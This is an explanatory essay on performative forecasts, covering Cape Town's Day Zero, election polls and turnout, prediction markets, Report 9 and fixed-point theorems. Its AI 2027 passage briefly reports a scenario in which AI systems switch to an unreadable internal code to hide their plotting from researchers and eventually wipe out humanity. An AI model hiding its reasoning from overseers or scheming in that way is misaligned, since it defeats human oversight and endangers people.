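# Performative policy forecasts: how predictions shown to decision-makers change what they predict

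## What it means for a forecast to change what it predicts

A performative forecast is one that affects the outcome it predicts once people see it. Economic outlooks, epidemic projections and traffic reports can all do this, because their readers can act on what they read. The effect is hard to avoid in public policy, since officials commission forecasts to act on them. Economists took up the problem in the 1920s, and sociologists and philosophers of science followed some decades later. Computer scientists began studying it only recently, in predictive models that alter the data they learn from.

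Cape Town's drought of 2017 and 2018 is a clear case of a forecast changing what it predicted. On 4 October 2017 the mayor released a disaster plan that put the usable water left in the dams at 27 percent and forecast that the city would run out by March 2018. On that date, which the council called "Day Zero", residents would have to start fetching water from collection points, where soldiers and police would keep order. Booysen, Visser and Burger (2018), in *Temporal case study of household behavioural response to Cape Town's "Day Zero"*, compared hot-water use in 33 Cape Town homes with use in 54 homes in northern provinces that had no drought. About a week after the plan came out, use in Cape Town began to drop relative to the north, and by the first week of November the gap had reached 21 litres per household per day. On 25 October, the provincial premier and the national water minister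 had assured residents that the city would probably not run dry. The gap stopped growing in mid-November and had shrunk to 6 litres by the Christmas holidays. It widened to 33 litres in late January, while the city was fining heavy users and tightening its limits, and narrowed again once the city moved Day Zero back to July. The taps stayed on, and in March 2018 the city announced that it had avoided Day Zero, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Cape Town Used Behavioral Science to Beat Its Water Crisis*.

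It is unclear how much of the saving came from the forecast alone. The metered homes were few and mostly affluent, their owners had chosen to take part, and the city was cutting water pressure and tightening water restrictions over the same months. But the timing fits the idea that people used less water when they expected it to run out and more after they heard it would last.

### The unread outcome

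The natural way to judge whether a forecast changed something is to compare what happened with the unread outcome, which is what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely than it would have been unread, and self-defeating if publishing it makes that outcome less likely. The Day Zero warning was probably self-defeating. The ministers' reassurance probably was too, on a smaller scale, because it seems to have reduced the water saving that would have made it true.

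Calling a forecast self-defeating or self-fulfilling doesn't settle whether it is accurate. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 60 percent if no forecast is announced. An official announces 60 percent, residents save hard, and the chance falls to 20 percent. The forecast is self-defeating and now wrong. Had she announced 35 percent, residents might have saved less, and the chance might have settled at exactly 35 percent. That forecast would also be self-defeating, because it lowered the risk, but it would be accurate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the terms more narrowly, defining a self-defeating prophecy as one that causes itself to be incorrect and a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that causes itself to be correct. The wider usage is more convenient for policy, where whether a forecast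 raises or lowers a risk often matters more than whether it is accurate.

Nobody ever observes the unread outcome. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, therefore compares the periods before and after people believe the prediction instead. His example comes from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist has a theory that predicts wheat prices correctly as long as he keeps it to himself. When he publishes it, growers learn from it that a glut is coming and plant less wheat, so the price rises. The theory's early success and later failure can both be observed.

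This helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because weather and demand also change from one period to the next. Harel's definition requires that the growers' reaction be enough to cause the failure, which is hard to establish without some idea of what the price would have done otherwise. The northern households in the Cape Town study are another substitute for what would have happened if nobody had read the forecast. They are a decent substitute for hot water, but there was no second city to compare for the dams.

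### Morgenstern, Merton, and Grunberg and Modigliani

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that would influence the outcome and so invalidate the forecast (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). He thought the problem was unique to social events and that better statistics could not solve it.

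The last step of that argument does not follow, because a forecast can influence its outcome and still come true. The best-known account of how this happens is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948). Merton told a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes it true. In a footnote he named its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", but did not pursue it.

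Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, which fits the bank example but excludes many other cases. For example, a teacher might hear that a pupil will do well and set harder exercises, and the pupil does well as a result. The pupil might have found another motive and done just as well without the prediction. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* still counts this as self-fulfilling because the prediction actually produced the result, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started one. A definition based on likelihood falls between these two. It doesn't require the belief to be false at the start, but it does require the prediction to change how likely the outcome is. If the pupil was certain to succeed anyway, the prediction doesn't meet this definition, even though it changed how the pupil succeeded.

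In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) drew the distinction between private and public predictions that most later work rests on. A public prediction can alter events, whereas a private one cannot because it reaches nobody who would act on it. They asked when a public prediction could still come true and showed, against Morgenstern, that under fairly general conditions some accurate public prediction exists. The word "public" can mislead in a policy setting. A confidential memo that only a minister reads is public in this sense if the minister acts on it, while a front-page report that everyone disbelieves is effectively private. Harel makes the second point against Buck, arguing that what matters is whether the people concerned come to believe the prediction.

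Philosophers of science have also called this phenomenon reflexive prediction or reactivity, and the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) adds Karl Popper's term, the "Oedipus effect".

### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts by leading the decision-maker to pick another policy, by changing what the people affected expect and do, or by changing the values of whoever reads it.

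Britain's response to Covid-19 shows how a forecast can change what it predicts by influencing decision-makers. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published a modelling study known as Report 9. According to White's *How models change the world*, the team predicted that the health service would be overwhelmed within weeks unless the government took drastic action. Within days the government dropped its existing strategy and brought in almost everything the team had recommended. The study may have influenced the government partly through its scientific advisers, according to *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021). Earlier in March the advisers had offered ministers a range of measures to choose from. On 16 March they discussed the Imperial study, including a graph comparing projected demand for critical-care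 beds with the number available. Two days later they made one unconditional recommendation, to close the schools.

A forecast can change what it predicts through the people affected, without any official acting on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. Merton's depositors, Buck's wheat growers and most of the households in Cape Town are also examples.

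The route through values is less familiar, and the evidence for it is thinner. Van Basshuysen and colleagues worry that pandemic modellers, by choosing to project deaths and critical-care demand, made those outcomes more salient than economic, social or psychological ones, and so led the public and the government to care about them more. They raise this as a possibility but do not measure it. Greater salience also need not mean a change of values, since a person can pay more attention to something without thinking it matters more. This route is still distinct, because even a perfectly accurate forecast of deaths could lead readers to judge the policy by a standard they did not hold before.

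For any of these routes, the direction of the effect can depend on how people measure the outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of police who send extra patrols wherever software predicts a high crime rate. If the crime rate counts crimes that the police record, the extra officers raise it by recording more crimes, and the prediction fulfils itself even though nobody in the area behaves differently. If the measure of crime doesn't depend on the patrols, and the patrols deter crime, the same prediction defeats itself.

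### Probability forecasts and how to score them

Few serious forecasts are unqualified predictions. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70 percent chance that Cape Town's dams will fall to 13.5 percent of capacity (the level at which the city would have shut off most of its supply) by 22 April. A single outcome cannot refute this forecast, because a 70 percent chance is compatible with the dams either reaching that level or not.

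A forecaster is calibrated if, over many such forecasts, events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Performative forecasts can also be calibrated because they caused the outcomes they predicted. If a widely believed analyst gives each of ten sound banks a 90 percent chance of collapse, and the resulting runs bring down nine, the analyst's record is perfectly calibrated.

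A scoring rule grades each forecast separately, and can serve as a way of paying forecasters. The best-known one is the squared-error score, or Brier score. Write *f* for the stated probability and *y* for the result, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster pays a penalty of (*f* − *y*)². Suppose she believes the chance is 70 percent. If she says so, she expects to pay 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 percent she expects to pay 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and retreating to 50 percent also costs her 0.25. In general, when she believes the probability is *p*, her expected penalty is

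*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the term (*f* − *p*)² depends on what she reports, and it is zero when she reports exactly what she believes. A rule that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes is called a proper scoring rule.

The algebra treats *p* as fixed. Boeken and colleagues point out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the event, an assumption that a 1956 paper states explicitly. If *f* changes *p*, the remainder *p*(1 − *p*) also changes, and the proof that an honest forecast gets the best expected score no longer holds.

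A conditional forecast is a set of forecasts, one for each policy that might be chosen. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures separately for several scenarios of future air pollution. Report 9 was also partly conditional. Critics later called the Imperial team too pessimistic because there were fewer deaths than it had projected under weaker measures, but the government had not stuck to weaker measures, so they were checking the wrong forecast. Conditioning on the policy accounts for a forecast's influence on the decision-maker, because the choice of policy then only determines which forecast to check. It does less to account for how the forecast changes the behavior of the people affected by the policy. Van Basshuysen and colleagues mention a German rule that limited gatherings to one household plus one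 other person. People could obey it by seeing the same friend every week or a different friend every night, and their choice may have depended on how alarming the published projections were.

### When accuracy and usefulness part

When a warning leads people to prevent the outcome it predicts, its forecast turns out to be wrong. The disaster plan of October 2017 predicted that Cape Town would run out of water in March 2018, but the city did not. The prediction may still have worked as a warning. Stellenbosch University quotes Booysen as saying that inciting fear was risky but may have been the most successful single intervention in how residents used water.

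Wording a forecast as a conditional closes some of this gap. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare epidemic modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. The patient changes his habits and lives. Nobody would call the doctor incompetent, and her forecast was not wrong, because it covered only what would happen if he carried on as before. But because he didn't, nobody can check whether it was right.

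A forecast can also be accurate without being useful. In a medical case from *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma, withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prognosis would have proved correct even if the patient could have recovered, and the outcome would give no one a reason to re-examine it. Merton saw the same thing in his bank example, where the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

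A missed forecast of disaster doesn't show that the warning worked, though, because the forecast may have been wrong from the start. A forecaster with a poor record also has an incentive to claim that people listened. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast. A useful effect also doesn't justify distorting the numbers. Van Basshuysen and colleagues would credit models for changing an epidemic for the better, but only in hindsight, and they reject building a model to produce that effect. They object on practical grounds as well as on principle, since a model designed to steer people could lose the credibility that made them listen to it.

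## Evidence that published forecasts change behaviour

A forecast and the behaviour that follows it often have a common cause. A dry winter leads forecasters to predict low dam levels, but it would also lead some residents to be careful with water without a published forecast. To isolate the forecast's effect, researchers need to compare people who face the same facts but see different forecasts, or see them on different days. Many of these comparisons come from elections, because pollsters publish on known dates and officials count how many people vote.

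### Win probabilities and turnout

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at between 70 and 99 percent. She lost, by around one percentage point or less in several decisive states. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, asked whether forecasts like these keep people at home. In a standard model of voting, a person votes if

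*PB* + *D* > *C*,

where *P* is the chance, as she sees it, of casting the deciding vote, *B* is what she gains if her side wins, *D* is her sense of duty and *C* is the cost of going to vote. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers *P*.

In their first experiment, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel read about an invented Senate race. Some read a projected vote share for the candidate who shared their views, and others read that candidate's chance of winning, based on the same simulated polls. People who read that the candidate would get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent on average, while those who read the equivalent forecast of an 87 percent chance of winning expected 64.6 percent, which would be a landslide.

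The second experiment was a game that randomly put each of 1,171 players on one of two teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning, and each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both drawn at random. The further the probability was from 50 percent, the less people voted. Compared with even odds, a 70 percent chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 90 percent chance lowered it by 6.9 points. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

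Chance alone decided who saw which number, so the game isolates the forecast's effect cleanly. It does so by leaving out most influences on a real vote, including duty, campaigns and friends who ask whether you have voted. The players also didn't do the calculation the theory describes. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25 percent chance of deciding the result, which is rare outside a near tie. Many people voted when their chance was much lower. Westwood and colleagues think that players judged roughly whether their vote might matter.

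Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. Their suggestion that forecasts hurt Clinton relies on a separate observation that the audience for forecasting websites leaned left. If most readers of a forecast support the favourite, the favourite will lose more votes than the opponent even when the effect on all readers is equal. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how many Clinton supporters stayed at home because of a forecast.

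The paper caused a public dispute. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that it should not have been published, because people in the experiment were underconfident when they saw probabilities, not overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) that he could not see what Silver was referring to. The first experiment does provide a basis for Silver's claim, because people who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning put the chance at only 69.9 percent when asked. The same people exaggerated the margin but understated the probability. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that both can be true, and that turnout depends on whether a race feels like a toss-up. Silver objected that nobody had tested this. His objection is fair for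 the survey but less so for the game, which recorded what people did regardless of what they believed.

The nearest thing to a failed replication comes from Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen. They also found that probabilities give people more extreme beliefs than margins do, but their pooled data from four studies with 854 people showed no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). Westwood's team replied that stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, and that about 93 percent of people in their own survey said they would vote whatever they had read, which left little room to detect an effect. Gelman also thought the null result was too noisy to be conclusive.

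Urminsky also argued that in a close race, a win probability and a forecast margin leave similar impressions, so the choice between them changes few minds. The choice matters more in a lopsided race, but a great many people would have to stay at home to change the winner. The choice of format therefore probably affects who wins less than its effect on beliefs would suggest.

### Polls and real ballots

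Polls measure how people intend to vote now, but voters also treat them as forecasts. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with more than 16,000 voters in 13 US states before the 2010 elections for governor. The researchers showed some voters the closest recent poll and others the most lopsided one, then checked official records to see who had voted. Beforehand, voters' median estimate of the chance that the margin would be under 100 votes was 10 percent, far too high by historical standards. Seeing the close poll raised estimates of that chance by 2.5 percentage points but did not change turnout.

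In 2014 they repeated the test with postcards sent to about 80,000 households. They again found no significant difference in turnout, and this time the sample was large enough to rule out that seeing a close poll instead of a lopsided one raised turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points.

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* by tracking daily turnout in Geneva around the release of 52 polls. A research institute publishes a final national poll before each Swiss federal referendum, usually 11 days ahead of the vote. Bursztyn and colleagues could track turnout by day because about 90 percent of Geneva's voters post their ballots, and the canton records each one on the day it arrives.

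When a poll was closer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between polls), turnout rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Cumulative turnout was still higher on the day of the vote, so the poll hadn't just led people to post their ballots earlier. Before the polls were released, turnout was no different in referendums with close polls than in the others. Campaigns bought more newspaper advertisements after a close poll, but only from the third day, too late to explain the initial rise in turnout.

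In the rest of the country, close polls raised turnout more in cantons where newspapers covered them more, which is also evidence that the coverage itself affected turnout. This held even for coverage in papers read mainly in another canton. The editors of those papers had little reason to respond to local interest in the vote.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest why the American experiments found no effect. Voters could see plenty of other polls before election day, so by the time they decided whether to vote, those shown a close poll and those shown a lopsided one may have believed much the same about how close the race was. Gerber and colleagues had anticipated this objection and report that the two groups' intentions didn't differ straight after seeing the poll either, although stated intentions are a weak measure, as the dispute over win probabilities showed. Some voters may also have thrown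 the postcards away unread. Westwood and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which news of a close race raised turnout among people who heard it by telephone, but not among people who got it on a postcard.

The two sets of results are compatible if one more message about a race adds little to what voters already know, while a poll that reaches a whole country adds a lot. The settings also differ in that Swiss voters receive their ballots at home and were deciding on policies, whereas the Americans were choosing governors.

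A larger effect comes from French overseas territories, which used to vote after mainland exit polls came out. According to a study that Westwood and colleagues cite, turnout was 12 percentage points lower under that arrangement. But an exit poll comes close to announcing the result, so this figure is better seen as a rough upper limit on how much an ordinary forecast could reduce turnout.

### Bandwagons and underdogs

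A turnout effect can make a forecast self-fulfilling or self-defeating only if it helps one side more than the other. In Switzerland it seems to have helped the side that was behind. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated the trailing side's support in each municipality from the local vote for the parties that endorsed it. After a closer poll, turnout rose more in municipalities where the trailing side had more support, and its share of the vote there was also higher. In their simulations, polls one standard deviation closer would have reversed the results of several referendums, including ones on immigration and pensions. The simulations depend on assumptions about who the extra voters were, because the ballots are secret.

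Researchers call this an underdog effect, but it doesn't follow that the polls were self-defeating. The study compares close polls with less close ones, whereas whether a poll defeats itself depends on what voters would have believed without it. If they would have expected an easy win for the leading side, a close poll brings out that side's opponents and makes the predicted win less likely. If they would have expected a close race, a poll with a wide lead keeps those opponents at home, and the same behaviour helps the prediction come true. Westwood and colleagues suspect the reverse of this second case happened in 2016, with a wide lead hurting the favourite.

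Other studies find a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards whoever is doing well. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* describes a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. In six survey experiments in Britain with more than 14,000 people, the political scientist Matthew Barnfield found that people expected a party to do better if its support had just risen to a given level than if they saw that level with no sign of growth. But people can expect a party to do well without voting for it. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of 22,557 French elections in which candidates who had narrowly come first in an earlier ranking gained from it. But those rankings came from real votes, which are more informative than a forecast.

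The findings differ partly because researchers study different decisions. The Swiss evidence is mainly about whether people vote, and the bandwagon experiments are mainly about whom they support. A party that rises in the polls could gain new supporters while some of its committed ones stay home because they expect it to win. So even if all of these findings are correct, they don't establish whether, in general, a forecast of victory makes victory more likely.

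### Prediction markets in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US midterm elections revived the argument about how forecasts affect voters. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others read the price as the event's probability. Before the elections, Fortune (2026) reported that traders might stake billions of dollars on them, and that election officials were discussing how to teach the public that market odds are not polls or vote counts. Officials worried that the odds could affect fundraising or discourage people from voting. By June, CNN was using Kalshi's odds in its coverage. An article in Fortune (2026) that month described how a campaign might bet on its own candidate in the hope that better odds would bring better coverage and persuade voters that the candidate could win.

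A small number of traders might be able to move the odds. *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, found that the top 1 percent of accounts were responsible for 68 percent of trading on Polymarket's congressional markets. Just ten accounts had placed bets on 426 of the 470 seats up for election. These figures don't show whether voters respond to the odds. A researcher who has studied these markets writes in *When Predictions Become News* that successful manipulation is rare and that there is little evidence of any effect on voters.

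The most developed argument that market prices change behaviour concerns donors, journalists and party leaders. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that a market price can coordinate people because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. A donor who privately doubts a candidate may keep giving until they infer from the price that other donors have doubts too. The paper's main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19 percent before his 27 June debate with Donald Trump to about 50 percent the next day, and he withdrew on 21 July.

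However, donors and party leaders had watched the same debate as the traders, so the price may have reflected their alarm without adding to it. Nechepurenko accepts that the size of the effect is unknown, and that measuring it would require events that move the odds without changing anything else.

He also proposes an index to predict which price moves will influence people. It multiplies measures of how long a move lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how widely the trading is spread among traders. He used his own judgement for some of the inputs because the data were missing, and he doesn't compare the scores with what donors or journalists went on to do. The debate gets a low score because Trump's price jumped by 11 percentage points afterwards but was only 2 points up four hours later. Yet Democrats turned against their candidate after this debate, so either a brief price move can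 influence people or the market had little to do with their reaction.

### A faulty forecast and the bond market

Nechepurenko thinks the evidence is strongest in finance. His example is the market-implied probability of a US interest rate cut in June 2024, which fell from about 50 percent to 19.4 percent in one day that April. Traders and firms used the new number to reprice their risks. But the probability fell because inflation had come in higher than expected, and people had good reason to react to the inflation figure itself, so the episode doesn't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the news.

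A mistaken forecast by FiveThirtyEight may have moved financial markets on the night of the 2018 US midterm elections. At around 8:15 p.m., the site's live forecast, based on partial vote counts, mistakenly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60 percent. They went on to lose it. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then moved above 50 percent, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Financial experts thought that traders were expecting higher spending and lower taxes under a Republican House, and so more inflation. They doubted that it was a coincidence, because little else was happening and the only market open was in Britain, where it was 1 a.m.

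This is a rare case of a forecast that moved because of a mistake, but it isn't a clean experiment, because traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them on their own. Most people had also already voted, so the forecast had very little chance of changing the result. The case is decent evidence that people with money at stake act on a published probability, but not that forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

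### The Imperial College study

Imperial College's Report 9 is a much more consequential case, and the evidence about its effects is of a different kind. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the report may have influenced the epidemic through the advice scientists gave, the policy ministers chose and the decisions individuals made. The first two influences act through decision-makers, and the third acts through the people affected.

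The evidence is best for scientific advice, because records link the advisers' discussion of the study to their recommendation to close schools. The case for an effect on policy depends more on timing. The strategy the government dropped is the closest available guide to what would have happened if decision-makers had not seen the forecast, but it is not a very good one, because governments abandon plans when conditions get worse, with or without a model.

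Conditions were also getting worse quickly. Italy had locked down its whole population on 9 March, British cases were climbing, and other European governments were closing schools. Without the Imperial study, ministers might have taken the same measures a week or two later. The study therefore seems more likely to have brought the decision forward than to have been the only reason for it. In an epidemic that doubles every few days, bringing a decision forward by a week would still be a large effect.

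The effect on individuals is the hardest to establish. On the day the study came out, the prime minister also asked everyone to avoid non-essential contact. Someone who stayed home that week might have been following his request, reacting to pictures of Italian hospitals or thinking about the projected deaths. The method that worked in Geneva can't separate these reasons, because the forecast and the request coincided. There was also no part of Britain that hadn't heard the news and could serve as a comparison, as the northern households did for Cape Town.

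### Forecasts of an AI race

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes a race between American and Chinese AI developers, and in one ending AI wipes out humanity. In a footnote, the team noted that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping the prediction will be self-fulfilling. They wrote that they "emphatically are not doing this" and that they hoped the events they described would not happen.

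The AI 2027 team did want to influence people. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander discusses a point in the scenario at which AI systems switch from reasoning in English to an internal code that people can't read. The switch prevents researchers from noticing that the AIs are plotting. Alexander hopes that when real researchers face the choice of whether to allow such a switch, they will ask themselves, "isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" He is hoping for a self-defeating forecast, but his hope is not evidence that the scenario has had this effect.

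In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this answer. Some think the scenario strengthened Vance's fear of losing a race to China, which would make a race more likely. Others are encouraged that a vice president discussed a pause without dismissing it. The interview is not enough to tell which view is right, because competition with China had shaped American technology policy for about a decade before *AI 2027* appeared. It shows that Vance read the scenario, but any effect on policy is conjecture.

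*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review by the research organisation RAND of forecasts about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted the review, and human researchers checked and revised it. It treats these forecasts as one input to strategy, alongside a decision-maker's goals, options, constraints and tolerance for risk, so two people who accept the same forecast can act on it differently. It also treats forecasts as an influence on AI development. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it down by reducing investment. Both effects are plausible, but the review doesn't measure either.

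Moore's law is a historical example of a forecast that changed behaviour. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. The industry came to plan around his prediction, and by 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association was using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate their long-term plans. In 1996 Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the predicted pace.

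The influence of Moore's law is better documented than that of any AI forecast, through published roadmaps and a statement from a central figure in the industry. But nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without a shared target. Chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to shrink components anyway, and the law may have synchronised their progress more than it sped it up.

The example may also have limited relevance to AI. Engineers could use Moore's law to work out how many components they needed to fit on a chip by a certain year, and anyone could check whether they had managed it. Forecasts of general AI are much harder to use as a target, because people disagree about what is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour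 was 2116.

### How strong the evidence is

The table summarises the evidence from each case. The second column matters most because it shows whether anything other than the forecast could explain the behaviour.

| Case | Why people saw different forecasts | What happened | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting game, Westwood and colleagues | Random assignment | Voting fell by 3.4 points at a 70 percent chance of winning | Artificial setting |
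| US elections for governor, Gerber and colleagues | Random assignment | No detectable change in turnout | Voters could see other polls |
| Swiss referendums, Bursztyn and colleagues | Some polls were closer than others, and all had known release dates | Turnout rose by 0.4 points a day for three days | One canton, and secret ballots |
| Faulty House forecast, 2018 | A forecasting error | Betting odds and bond yields moved | Traders saw the same partial counts |
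| Biden's withdrawal odds, 2024 | No comparison | Biden withdrew within a month | Everyone had watched the debate |
| Report 9, 2020 | No comparison | Advice and policy changed within days | The epidemic was getting worse |
| Moore's law | No comparison | The industry planned around it | Firms were competing anyway |
| *AI 2027* | No comparison | The vice president read it | No known effect on a decision |

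The Swiss study is the most convincing because it combines real votes with a known release date, and it shows that a forecast can change the behaviour of the people affected. The evidence for the route through decision-makers is weaker because a researcher can show different polls to thousands of voters, but a country has only one cabinet, which decides only once whether to lock down in March 2020. The effects are not necessarily smaller, though. If Report 9 brought that decision forward by even a few days, it changed far more than any of the polls did. None of these studies tested the route through values by measuring whether a forecast changed what people cared about.

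## When a published forecast can still come true

A forecaster who knows that people will react to her forecast can try to adjust for the reaction, but people will then react to the adjusted number, which may also be wrong. This regress made Morgenstern pessimistic. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a published forecast of market prices can still come true, and the political scientist Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts.

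The response function *R* gives the outcome, *R*(*p*), that follows from publishing a forecast *p*. A fixed point is a forecast that equals the outcome its publication produces, so that *R*(*p*) = *p*. The 1954 result is that *R* has a fixed point if forecasts and outcomes lie in a bounded range, such as 0 to 1, and *R* is continuous. Continuous means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes by a tiny amount.

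For a single probability, the proof starts from the gap *R*(*p*) − *p* between the outcome and the forecast. The gap can't be negative at *p* = 0 or positive at *p* = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. It changes without jumping as *p* rises from 0 to 1, so it must be zero at some *p*, where the forecast is true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument using a square with forecasts along the bottom, outcomes up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal or leave the square. For several quantities at once, such as inflation and unemployment, the conclusion follows from a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

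### Finding the true forecast

The theorem proves that a true forecast exists but not that anyone can find it. The following three invented examples have the same fixed point.

Let *p* be the published forecast of the chance of a shortage. Motorists who expect a fuel shortage fill their tanks, which makes one more likely, and the actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Residents who expect a water shortage save water, which makes one less likely, and the actual chance is 0.9 − 0.5*p*. Suppose that without a forecast people would behave as if they had read "40 percent". The chance would then be 50 percent for the fuel shortage and 70 percent for the water shortage. Publishing a forecast of 60 percent raises the chance of a fuel shortage to 60 percent and lowers the chance of a water shortage to 60 percent. The fuel forecast is therefore self-fulfilling and the water forecast is self-defeating, but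 both are accurate.

The last example is a traffic jam on a road that drivers are quick to avoid. If the published forecast is *p*, the chance of a jam is 1.5 − 1.5*p*, cut off at 0 and 1, so 60 percent is again a true forecast.

Suppose the forecaster drafts a forecast of 50 percent instead of solving the equation. She works out what chance that forecast would produce, makes that her next draft, and repeats the process. The table shows her drafts in percent.

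| Draft | Fuel shortage | Water shortage | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 93.8 |
| 5 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 100 |
| 7 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 100 |

The fuel and water drafts both converge to 60, the first from below and the second from alternate sides. Whether drafts converge depends on the slope of the response function, which is how many points the outcome moves when the forecast rises by one. A slope of 0.5 or −0.5 halves the error with each draft. For the traffic jam the slope is −1.5, so each error is one and a half times the last until the drafts hit the limits, after which they alternate between 0 and 100 indefinitely. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, if the outcome never moves by more than some constant fraction below one of the change in the forecast, there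 is exactly one fixed point and repeated revision converges to it from any starting point.

A forecast of 60 percent would still come true despite the flipping. Roger Buck, the philosopher with the wheat example, had taken the theorem to be about a series of corrected forecasts that eventually matches what the public does. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this a tempting mistake. A forecaster who knows the response function can solve for 60 percent and publish it the first time. If she has to learn by trial and error, smaller corrections help. Moving the traffic forecast only halfway towards the last outcome each time takes it from 50 to 62.5 to 59.4, and it soon settles at 60.

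The slope also affects how bad a near miss looks. If she publishes 58 percent, the chance of a fuel shortage is 59 percent, that of a water shortage 61 and that of a traffic jam 63, so the same two-point mistake leaves her off by one, three and five points. Self-fulfilling reactions therefore make a forecaster's mistake look smaller than it is, and self-defeating ones make it look larger.

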